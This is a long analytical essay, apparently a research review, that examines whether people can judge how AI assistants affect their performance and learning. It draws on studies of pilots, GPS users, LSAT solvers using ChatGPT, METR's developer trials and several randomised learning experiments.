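A researcher can measure self-reported change by asking people to rate themselves twice, perhaps a year apart, and subtracting one rating from the other. The result is misleading if people's standards change in between, which is called response shift. For example, a translator might give herself 8 out of 10 in January, spend a year comparing her work with an AI assistant's polished drafts, and give herself a 6 in December. The survey would record a decline even though her own translations were as good as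 ever. If the assistant had instead made her careless about style, she could lose skill and still give herself an 8.

The usual remedy is to ask people in December both how good they are now and how good they were in January. Researchers call the second question a "thentest". People should apply the same standard to both answers, but the second now depends on memory. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) list several ways this memory can be wrong when people have just completed a training programme. Trainees may exaggerate the programme's effect to justify their effort or to impress others. They may also assume that it worked and infer from that how good they must have been before, which psychologists call an implicit theory of change.

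Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed this kind of reconstruction in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). They randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list and had everyone rate their study skills at the start. The course did not improve grades. But students who had taken it afterwards remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them, and so believed they had improved. Students on the waiting list did not revise their memories this way.

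A theory of change can also lead people to report a decline that never happened. A worker who has read that chatbots weaken the mind, and has used one every day for a year, may assume that she used to think more clearly. A colleague who believes AI makes people more capable may remember his earlier work as worse than it was. Their answers would then partly reflect what they have heard about AI, which makes it hard to interpret surveys in which large groups of workers report opposite effects.

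Research on students suggests that people report improvement partly out of habit. *Measuring how college affects students* (Bowman and Hill, 2011) found that first-year students' reported gains were strongly influenced by the wish to look good and by a general tendency to report gains. Someone with that tendency will say she has improved at whatever she is asked about, so a survey of AI users would count her as helped by the tool.

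People's accuracy depends somewhat on the type of skill. Bowman told The Cavalier Daily (2011), a student newspaper, that reported and measured gains differed most for critical thinking and moral reasoning. Students were a bit more accurate about gains in self-understanding or in their understanding of students from other racial backgrounds. Many workers who use AI told SurveyMonkey that they had improved at critical thinking, one of the two skills with the largest gap.

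The near-zero correlations that Bowman found between reported and measured gains are not entirely the students' fault. Measured gains contain the errors of two tests. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, and that the two sets of scores are equally spread and correlate at 0.6. The reliability of the gain is then

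(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

Even if students knew their true gains exactly, their reports would correlate with the measured gains at only √0.5, or about 0.71. Noise of this size would weaken a real relationship, but not enough to hide it almost completely.

### Did people notice losses under earlier automation?

Pilots and drivers relied on automation long before office workers had chatbots. Their experience would be a useful guide if researchers had asked them how their skills had changed and then checked their answers, but the best-known studies asked about other things.

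In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they reported rarely practising. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

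The pilots reported how often they practised and what they were thinking about, but these reports are not judgments about whether they had lost skill. Someone relying on their reports of infrequent practice would have expected their control of the aircraft to suffer, but the bigger problems were in other areas. The study had no earlier test of the same pilots for comparison, so it can't show how much of their difficulty came from losing skill.

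Practice seems to matter for some skills. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. A pilot can count her recent hand-flown approaches more easily than she can judge whether her handling has become less precise, so a question about practice may be more useful than one about skill. But the results from the 747 simulator suggest that asking about practice won't work equally well for every part of the job.

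Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) came closer to measuring a decline in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They asked 50 regular drivers about their lifetime GPS use and tested their spatial memory in virtual environments. Heavier users did worse when they had to find their own way. Three years later, they retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply.

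Thirteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody assigned them to use GPS, so poor navigators might have used it more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this, noting that heavier users did not start using GPS because they felt they had a poor sense of direction. But that argument assumes people know how good their sense of direction is. A driver with weak spatial memory may use GPS constantly, rarely get lost, and see no reason to think she is a bad navigator.

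## Can people tell how well they did with AI help?

The quality of work just finished with an AI assistant should be one of the easiest things for a user to self-report. The work is in front of her, and she doesn't have to imagine what she could do alone or remember what she could do last year.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* and later published in a journal as *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. They had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside the questions and had to send it at least one message per question. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many of the 20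 they had got right.

On average, participants scored 12.98 but thought they had scored 16.50. Nobody scored above 16.

Participants also overrated ChatGPT. On average, they guessed that it would score 17.74 on its own. When Fernandes and colleagues ran the test 100 times with ChatGPT alone, it averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it. The average guess is a little unreliable, because the guesses vary more than is possible on a scale from 0 to 20, so some people must have entered higher numbers. But the researchers divided participants into four groups by score, and in the two groups with no sign of this problem, the average guesses were 17.68 and 18.00.

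Much of the error therefore seems to come from users misjudging the tool rather than their own reasoning. 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does this and believes ChatGPT gets about 18 questions right has good reason to expect a similar score. The size of the error also depends on the model's accuracy. GPT-4o got about a third of these questions wrong. With a more accurate model, a participant who guessed 17 could be right without having monitored her work any better.

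### How much did they think ChatGPT had helped?

On average, participants also estimated that they would have scored 11.61 without ChatGPT, so they believed it had raised their scores by 16.50 − 11.61 = 4.89 points. Nobody tested these participants without ChatGPT, but Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths had earlier given the same questions to 3,543 people working without AI, who averaged 9.45. On that comparison, ChatGPT added 12.98 − 9.45 = 3.53 points, and participants overestimated its benefit by 1.36 points.

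The comparison is fair only if both groups were equally good at logic, which is uncertain because participants weren't randomly assigned to them. The ChatGPT users' estimated gain of 4.89 points was correct if they would have averaged 8.1 alone, but if they would have averaged 11, ChatGPT added only 2 points. An unaided group in Study 2 scored 9.71, which suggests that 9.45 is a reasonable baseline. But even a perfect group average can't show whether any individual participant knew how much ChatGPT had helped her.

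If the baseline is right, participants overrated their score with ChatGPT by about 3.5 points and their score without it by about 2.2. The benefit of ChatGPT is the difference between the two scores, so these errors partly cancel, and participants judged the benefit more accurately than either score.

In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, working with ChatGPT did not make participants think more highly of their own reasoning. Before the task, they expected to get 11.64 questions right without AI, and afterwards their estimate was 11.61. In Ward's experiments, using Google made people expect to do better without it. The difference may be that Fernandes and colleagues asked separately about performance with and without AI, which probably reminded people that they had had help.

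### Did AI cause the overconfidence?

Study 1 had no group working without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues added one in Study 2. They recruited 500 people and had half use ChatGPT and half work alone. They promised participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. They analysed the results of 452 people.

| Group | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
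| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In Study 2, people using ChatGPT overestimated their scores by about as much as people working alone. Using ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount. A comparison of Study 1 with Jansen's sample had suggested that AI roughly doubled this overestimation, but Study 2 did not confirm that.

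The comparison in Study 2 has its own problems. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people working alone but only 5 of the 250 using ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly. ChatGPT users also had less room to overestimate their scores, because they scored closer to the maximum of 20. If we count mistakes instead of right answers, ChatGPT users were further off in percentage terms. They made 6.7 mistakes on average and thought they had made 2.9, an underestimate of 57%. People working alone made 10.3 and thought they had made 6.4, an underestimate of 38%. In both groups, about four mistakes per person went unnoticed.

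ChatGPT also made little difference to how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The area under the curve, which measures this ability, averaged 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, where 0.5 is chance. ChatGPT users' average confidence was 86 out of 100 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones, so their confidence would have been little help in deciding which answers to check. Their estimated and actual scores correlated at 0.34, close to the average of 0.29 that Zell and Krizan found in research without AI.

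The promised bonus was only 50 pence, so people might judge themselves more accurately if it were larger. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment in which payment helped somewhat. Without AI, people answered 27% of questions correctly and admitted not knowing 44% of the time. With AI advice, these figures fell to 9% and 3%, and paying people raised them only to 16% and 8%. Here, AI did make people worse at recognising what they didn't know. The advice also lowered their accuracy, whereas ChatGPT raised scores on the law-school questions.

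In *Explaining Too Much?*, a 2026 follow-up from the same research group, 559 people solved ten similar problems. Some saw only the model's answer, while others also saw a summary of its reasoning. Those who saw the summary trusted the model more and found it more pleasant to use, but they scored no better, which suggests that the summary didn't help them catch the model's mistakes.

### Did AI knowledge or ability make a difference?

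Fernandes and colleagues asked the ChatGPT users to rate their own AI literacy. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2.

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, co-author Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the data do not show that literacy is the cause. Technical understanding had a correlation of 0.2 with overestimation, so it accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Participants also rated their own literacy, so someone who rates herself generously on everything would appear both more knowledgeable about AI and more overconfident.

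Kruger and Dunning described a pattern in which weak performers overrate themselves most, but this pattern was not clearly present among people using ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates a group's general tendency to overestimate from "metacognitive noise". When noise is above 1, people's estimates rise less steeply than their skill, so weak performers overrate themselves more than strong ones. They estimated noise at 1.78 in Jansen's unaided sample and 1.53 in the unaided group of Study 2. Among ChatGPT users, it was 1.01 in Study 1 and 1.13 in Study 2, neither clearly different from 1.

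*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that low and high performers using AI overestimated their scores by similar amounts. But in Study 1, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by 4.5 points and the 22 highest by 1.7. A general bias can produce a gap like this, partly because high scorers have less room to overestimate.

Weak performers may not have become more self-aware. With ChatGPT's help, most people scored closer to what ChatGPT scored alone, so there were smaller differences in performance for them to notice. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made participants equally skilled but unaware of how well they were doing.

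### Developers who thought they were faster

Programmers judging their speed have an advantage over people judging their answers to logic questions, because they can look at a clock. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best tools available.

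Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% cut. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but a 20% time saving is well outside that range. Economists and machine-learning researchers who forecast the result also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

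Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from the time developers reported spending on each task, so the developers' own reports contradicted their overall impression. To notice the slowdown, they would have had to compare averages across different tasks, because nobody did the same task twice. They may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier, much as the physics students seem to have taken a smooth lecture as a sign of learning. The trial did not test that explanation.

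These results are for the tools of early 2025, and METR's later estimates differ. In August 2025 it began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

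METR thinks the true savings were larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which developers expected AI to help most. METR also offered $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, which may have added to the problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still concludes that the newer models probably speed developers up materially. Developers who now say AI saves them time are probably right, but METR has no reliable measurement against which to check their estimates of how much.

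Developers may also know which tasks AI will speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the later data, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers could predict to some extent where AI would save more time, even if their estimates were biased.

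Workers' own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median answers were three times the speed and 1.4 to 2 times the value. These answers can be consistent, because a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but the dashboard may be worth so little that she would never have spent a day on it.

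Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. ClawdBytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026) reports that the researchers attribute this to staff knowing that people overestimate in such surveys. The staff may have corrected for that tendency, or AI may help them less.

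A threefold speed-up is far more than either METR trial found. But the gap doesn't measure how wrong the workers were, because the survey covered different people using newer tools and included the kinds of task that developers had kept out of the trial.

### Handing over memory and judgment

AI can also make people less confident than they should be. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgment. With a sick patient, for example, memory support could mean keeping track of the symptoms, and judgment support could mean suggesting a diagnosis.

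Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who worked without support. Those who handed over judgment alone became overconfident. Those who handed over both memory and judgment became underconfident, so they may have been doing better than they realised.

One guess at the cause is that someone who still remembers the details of a case can follow the AI's conclusion and feel that she reached it herself. If the AI also keeps track of the details, she may have less to check its conclusion against, and so doubt it even when it is right.

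The finding that people were best calibrated without support seems to conflict with Study 2 of Fernandes and colleagues, where people working alone were just as overconfident as ChatGPT users. The difference in tasks may be enough to explain this. ChatGPT users could also choose how much of the work to delegate, and if some ways of delegating raise confidence and others lower it, the effects could cancel out on average.

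Doctors' self-ratings could mislead a hospital comparing two diagnostic systems. If one system only suggests diagnoses and the other also tracks symptoms, doctors might overrate their own work with the first and underrate it with the second, even if both were equally accurate.

### From assisted work to lost skill

None of these experiments measured skill loss. Fernandes and colleagues studied single sessions that averaged less than an hour, Cheatle and Banks compared people's confidence with their accuracy on the decisions they were making, and METR measured how long tasks took. People can badly misjudge their AI-assisted work and still be right about whether they have lost skill.

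People who misjudge their own performance could still lose skills without noticing, as in the earlier example of a programmer who has forgotten how to spot a security flaw. But this is a prediction about what might happen over months or years, and these experiments did not follow people for that long.

Even an accurate report that AI saves more time than it used to can be misleading. Suppose a task takes a developer 100 minutes alone and 90 minutes with AI, a saving of 10%. If she loses skill and now needs 110 minutes alone but still 90 with AI, the saving rises to 18%. She would be right that AI saves her more time than before, but only because she had become slower without it.

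The ten developers who took part in both METR trials were slower with AI in the first and apparently faster with it in the second. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but the developers may also have become slower without AI, which would make the time saved by using it look larger. Comparing their unaided times from the two trials wouldn't show whether this happened, because they chose different tasks each time and some left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

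Reluctance to work without AI isn't good evidence of lost skill either. One developer in the second trial compared doing too much "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. This suggests that the developer preferred working with AI, but not that they had become worse at working without it.

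## Do learners notice when AI has reduced what they learned?

Researchers can find out whether AI reduces learning by randomly assigning people to practise with or without an assistant, then testing everyone unaided. Asking participants how much they learned, or how well they expect to do on the test, shows whether they noticed any loss. Several recent experiments have done both. They mostly concern never-skilling, because they measure how much people gained from practice.

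If AI lowers the average test score in such an experiment and learners can tell how much they know, the AI users should rate their knowledge lower on average than people who practised alone. Each learner judges only her own knowledge, and the researchers compare the group averages. Her task is easier than judging whether AI held her back, because she doesn't need to know how she would have done in the other group or suspect that AI affected her learning.

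### A loss that barely showed in students' ratings

In the best-known of these experiments, the students' ratings hardly differed between groups, although their exam results did. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students practised by themselves, and then they took a closed-book exam without a computer. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

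The groups differed only in how they practiced. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers. In the table, each chatbot group's score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

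| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score, no AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same.

After each exam, the students filled in a short survey. Bastani and colleagues give the exact questions in their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. One was "How much do you think you learned from this whole class session?", with five answers from "A great deal" to "Nothing at all". Another was "How well do you think you performed in this quiz?", with answers from "Excellent" to "Very Poorly".

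In a model with units comparable to standard deviations, students who had used GPT Base rated their learning 0.08 lower than the textbook group did and their exam performance 0.02 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but their actual exam scores were about 0.2 standard deviations lower. Students who had used GPT Tutor rated their exam performance 0.13 higher than the textbook group did, a statistically significant difference, but they scored no better.

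The data don't settle whether GPT Base users noticed their loss, although the usual summary is that they didn't. The 95% confidence interval for their learning rating runs from about 0.24 lower to 0.08 higher, so they could have noticed much of the loss or none of it. The interval for their performance rating runs from 0.17 lower to 0.13 higher, which is less consistent with their having noticed much of it. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they don't account for students in the same class giving similar answers.

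The ratings contained some information, since students with better grades from the previous year rated their exam performance higher and also scored higher. These students may have sensed how the exam had gone, or they may just have been reporting how well they usually do in maths. A student who relied on her usual performance could rank herself fairly accurately among her classmates and still miss the effect of one session with a chatbot.

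The survey also asked how useful the practice had been for solving the exam questions, which is closer to a question about cause. GPT Base users rated their practice slightly more useful than the textbook group did, though the difference could be due to chance. Their practice had actually prepared them less well. GPT Tutor users rated theirs clearly more useful, although it had prepared them about as well as the textbook group's.

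Press accounts have sometimes gone further than the survey. The Hechinger Report wrote that students did not think ChatGPT had caused them to learn less, but Bastani and colleagues never asked them that. A GPT Base user who said she had learned "moderately" might also have believed that she would have learned more from a textbook. The mismatch appears only when the researchers compare her group with another one. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, adds that even high-achieving students were overly optimistic, but the working paper's survey analysis does not report high achievers' answers separately.

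Students also said how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have AI help. GPT Base users offered about 2.2 minutes more than the textbook group, and GPT Tutor users 3.7 minutes more. These answers provide little evidence about whether students knew what they had learned, because a student who realises that she can't solve the problems also has good reason to want AI help.

*AI Meets the Classroom* also found that access to a language model led students to think they had learned more than they had, according to Notes by Lex. Students with strong prior knowledge benefited more from using the model, while those with weaker foundations learned less with it than without it. Two students could therefore both say that AI had helped them learn when it had helped only one of them.

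### Learners who reported learning less

Programmers and statistics students did give lower ratings after practising with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps Python programs do several things at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

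The AI users scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the other programmers, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. In a survey after the quiz, they also rated their own learning lower on a seven-point scale.

Shen and Tamkin's chart and text show that the group without AI rated their learning higher. Some retellings reverse this, including a HackerNoon article that describes the AI users as having "felt like they were learning more", which would mean they had not noticed learning less. Shen and Tamkin's finding is tentative because they do not report a significance test for it, and with 26 people in each group, a modest difference in ratings could be chance.

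The participants' comments support it, though. Five of the nine AI users who left feedback mentioned gaps in their understanding or regretted not engaging more closely with Trio or the assistant's explanations. One wrote, "By using the AI assistant, I feel like I got lazy", and said they had read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have. Another thought the time limit had pushed them to produce code before they understood it. None of the four commenters in the other group said anything similar, and one said the tasks had helped them understand Trio well.

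Thirteen volunteers can't represent all 52 participants, and nobody can check whether the person who felt lazy would have scored higher without AI. But these comments suggest how people might notice a loss. The programmer who felt lazy only had to remember reading the introduction less closely than usual, rather than sense a missing skill.

These results fit poorly with the idea that easy practice makes people feel they have learned more. The AI users found the Trio tasks easier than the other programmers did and ran into fewer errors (a median of one, compared with three). If they had judged by those cues alone, they should have rated their learning higher. The quiz may have corrected their impression, or experienced programmers may know that they learn little from code they merely paste in.

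The two groups found the quiz similarly difficult, so difficulty ratings alone would not have shown Shen and Tamkin that one group knew less. A programmer who had learned the material could find the quiz hard because she was working through the problems, and another could because she didn't recognise the concepts.

Shen and Tamkin report learning ratings only for the AI users as a whole, so we can't tell whether those who learned least knew it. Quiz scores varied with how people had used the assistant. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. The AI users' lower average learning rating could come from people who delegated heavily and realised what they had missed, or from careful users who rated themselves harshly.

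Ballotti (2026), in *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, examined whether AI makes students overconfident, as some earlier research on hints had suggested it might. Students watched a statistics lecture and then worked on practice problems. Ballotti randomly assigned them to have AI throughout, after a delay, or not at all. They then estimated how well they would do on a test without outside help, and took a test of what they had learned.

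Students with constant access to AI expected to do worse than those with no AI, and practising with AI did harm their learning. Ballotti did not find the expected overconfidence. Students with delayed access did not expect significantly lower scores than those with no AI, and the delay did not significantly improve learning. The dissertation's abstract also mentions small positive effects of AI-assisted practice on both expected and actual performance. These are hard to reconcile with the overall harm unless they were indirect, for example because students with AI got more of the practice problems right.

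Learners can notice that AI has reduced what they learned and still underestimate by how much. If AI lowered students' scores by 10 points but the scores they expected by only 2, a teacher who relied on their estimates would think the loss was a fifth of its true size.

### When there was little loss to notice

If learners haven't lost a skill, they aren't wrong to report no loss. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 UK adults practise fraction arithmetic and then take a test without AI. Despite the paper's title, this is again closer to never-skilling. Many participants must have learned fractions at school, but without an earlier test the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had got worse.

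The study randomly assigned people to five conditions. One group had no AI. The other four had an assistant that gave hints by default and a complete answer only when explicitly asked. One of these four groups also received written feedback on how they were using the assistant, another earned more points for asking for less help, and a third had both.

Everyone with an assistant knew before starting that they would take the test without it. Participants worked through ten practice problems and saw the correct solution after each one. They then predicted how many of the six test problems they would get right. The average prediction is the average score minus the average underestimate, both shown in the table.

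| Condition | Test score out of 6 | Predicted score | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| AI only | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| AI and feedback | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.60 |
| AI and points scheme | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.68 |
| AI, feedback and points scheme | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.55 |

Every group did better than it had predicted. On the law-school questions, by contrast, people overestimated their scores by almost 4 points out of 20, with or without ChatGPT. Many adults probably think of themselves as bad at fractions, and the participants had just seen the solution to every problem they got wrong.

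AI access made little difference to the test results. The AI-only group scored 2.6 percentage points lower than the group without AI, with a confidence interval from 10.3 points lower to 5.1 points higher. The experiment did not detect a loss, but a moderate one is possible. The assistant's design may explain the small difference, since fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for a complete answer.

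Maier and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in prediction error across the five groups. This doesn't rule out an effect of AI on people's judgments, because they tested for any difference among all five groups, which makes a small difference between two of them easy to miss. Comparing just the AI-only and no-AI groups, using the reported averages and spreads, gives a gap of 0.40 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.78. This comparison is only suggestive because it was chosen after the results were known.

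If the gap is real, practising with AI made people slightly more optimistic relative to their scores, which made their predictions more accurate on average because people were too pessimistic to begin with. The same shift would have made predictions less accurate in a group that already overrated itself. A small average error among AI users therefore doesn't rule out an effect of AI on how they judge themselves.

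Individual students' predictions were often far from their actual scores. Within each group, the errors had a standard deviation of about 1.6 problems on a six-problem test. A tutor who used one student's prediction to decide whether she needed more practice would often be wrong, even though the group's average prediction was off by less than one problem.

People were better at judging individual answers. After each test problem, they rated their confidence that their answer was right. The area under the curve, which measures how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), averaged between 0.70 and 0.76 in the five groups, compared with about 0.62 on the law-school questions. Practising with AI did not significantly change it. The averages leave out 303 of the 704 participants because they got every problem right or every problem wrong, which left nothing to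 compare. Six answers per person are too few to say much about any individual, but on the whole the remaining participants had a reasonable idea of which of their answers to doubt.

Before practising, participants had also rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that they could do the task without AI. Among those who later had an assistant, each extra point of confidence was associated with 2.4 times the odds of getting a test problem right. Less confident participants also asked for more complete answers, and participants who asked for more complete answers did worse on the test.

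The heaviest users of the assistant were already less confident before they used it. A survey after the experiment would probably have found that they thought they were bad at fractions. They would have been right, but readers of the survey could easily have blamed the AI for a weakness that was there before. Asking for answers may have held these participants back further, and the data can't separate that effect from the weakness they started with.

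### Can feedback help without improving self-judgment?

The written feedback changed how people used the assistant. After each practice problem, a language model described how the participant had used the assistant, how that had affected their practice, and something they might want to notice. For example, the feedback might be that the assistant had produced the working, so the participant had practised reading a solution rather than finding one. Maier and colleagues instructed the model not to recommend using the assistant less, because they wanted to see how people would regulate their own use rather than how obedient they were.

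People who received this feedback asked for complete answers on a smaller share of problems, by about 5 percentage points, and scored about 5 points higher on the test. The evidence for the higher scores is modest. The confidence interval runs from 0.1 points lower to 10.7 points higher, and the result is statistically significant only under the one-sided test that the researchers had committed to in advance. The points scheme did not significantly improve scores. People who had it used the assistant on fewer problems, but a large share of their requests were still for the complete answer.

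The feedback did not noticeably improve people's predictions or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It covered only how they had practised, not whether their answers were correct or how skilled they were. A student who reads that the assistant did the last problem can decide to attempt the next one herself without being any better able to predict her score.

A company could therefore reduce the harm from an AI assistant without making its users any better at reporting it, or improve their reporting without reducing the harm. The programmers who told Shen and Tamkin that they had been lazy seem to have understood quite well what had happened, but only after the quiz, when it was too late to practise differently.

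### Why did only some learners notice?

The experiments disagree even when AI clearly reduced learning.

| Experiment | AI users' unaided scores, compared with the no-AI group | AI users' self-ratings, compared with the no-AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Lower | About the same |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | About the same | Same for learning, higher for exam performance |
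| Shen and Tamkin | Lower | Lower |
| Ballotti, constant access | Lower | Lower |
| Maier and colleagues, AI only | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The wording of the questions probably explains part of the disagreement. The Turkish students rated how much they had learned from the "whole class session", which included the teacher's lesson. Every group had the same kind of lesson, so a student could honestly say she had learned a lot even if the practice had taught her little. If Bastani and colleagues had asked only about the practice problems, a difference might have been easier to see.

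Their question about exam performance has a different problem, which is that students would most naturally answer it by comparing themselves with their classmates. Its middle options were "Above Average", "Average" and "Below Average", and everyone in a class had the same chatbot. If GPT Base lowered the whole class's scores, a student in the middle could still correctly answer "Average". Not everyone can have answered this way, because GPT Tutor users rated themselves higher as a group. But some of the apparent failure to notice could have come from students who correctly judged their place in the class.

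Maier and colleagues avoided both problems by asking participants to predict how many of six questions they would answer correctly on a test they knew would be unaided. Ballotti also asked about a test without outside help. To answer such a question, people have to imagine working alone, whereas people asked how much they learned can think about how well the practice went.

The material may also matter. Nobody in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had used Trio before, so whatever they knew about it came from the past hour, and they could judge how much they had learned by how much they now knew. The Turkish students were revising topics they had already covered, so a student who solved an exam problem would have had trouble telling whether she had learned the method that day or weeks earlier.

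This is compatible with the earlier finding that people judge themselves more accurately on familiar tasks, because that finding concerns how good people are rather than what a particular hour of practice added. An experienced cook knows how well she makes bread but may struggle to say whether last Saturday's class improved it, while a complete beginner can say fairly easily what the class taught her.

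The studies also differed in the feedback learners got during practice, though this explains less. Maier and colleagues' participants saw the correct solution after every problem. The AI-only group had asked for the complete answer on only 18% of the problems, so they could usually learn something about their own work from the solution. Most GPT Base users asked for the answer, and the chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it on the practice problems. Students who copied its answers learned little about what they could do themselves, whether the answers were right or wrong.

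GPT Tutor did tell students whether their answers were correct, but it was also instructed to be encouraging, "letting the student know they are capable of working out the problem", which may have made them overconfident. Students scored about 65% in practice with its help, and then about 32% in the exam. A student who had just solved most of the practice problems with friendly hints could easily have thought the exam had gone better than it had. Bastani and colleagues did not test this explanation, and GPT Base users, whose practice scores rose less, did not overrate their exam performance in the same way.

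Feedback can't explain the programmers' ratings either, since the AI users ran into fewer errors and still said they had learned less. They gave their ratings after the quiz, which may have exposed gaps in what they had learned. But the timing of the question doesn't separate the learners who noticed from those who didn't, because the Turkish students also gave their ratings after an exam and Ballotti's students made their estimates beforehand.

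Warning learners that the test will be unaided seems unlikely to be enough. Maier and colleagues gave such a warning, and according to Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin's participants knew that a quiz would follow, although the researchers encouraged them to work as quickly as possible. The Turkish students had even more reason to expect a test, because each session ended with one that counted towards their grades. Yet in the fourth session, they still most often opened conversations with GPT Base by asking for the answer, and next most often by pasting in the question. A warning may make people's predictions more realistic by reminding them that they won't have the AI, but expecting a test did not stop these students from using the chatbot in a way that hurt their results.

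Another possible explanation is that the learners who seemed to notice simply believed that AI is bad for learning, like the worker in the earlier example who had read that chatbots weaken the mind. Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that chatbots were still a novelty in schools in autumn 2023, when the Turkish experiment took place. Shen and Tamkin published their results in 2026, as did Ballotti, after years of public warnings about AI and laziness.

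People who believe that AI is bad for learning would be right when it does harm and wrong when it helps, as it sometimes does. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

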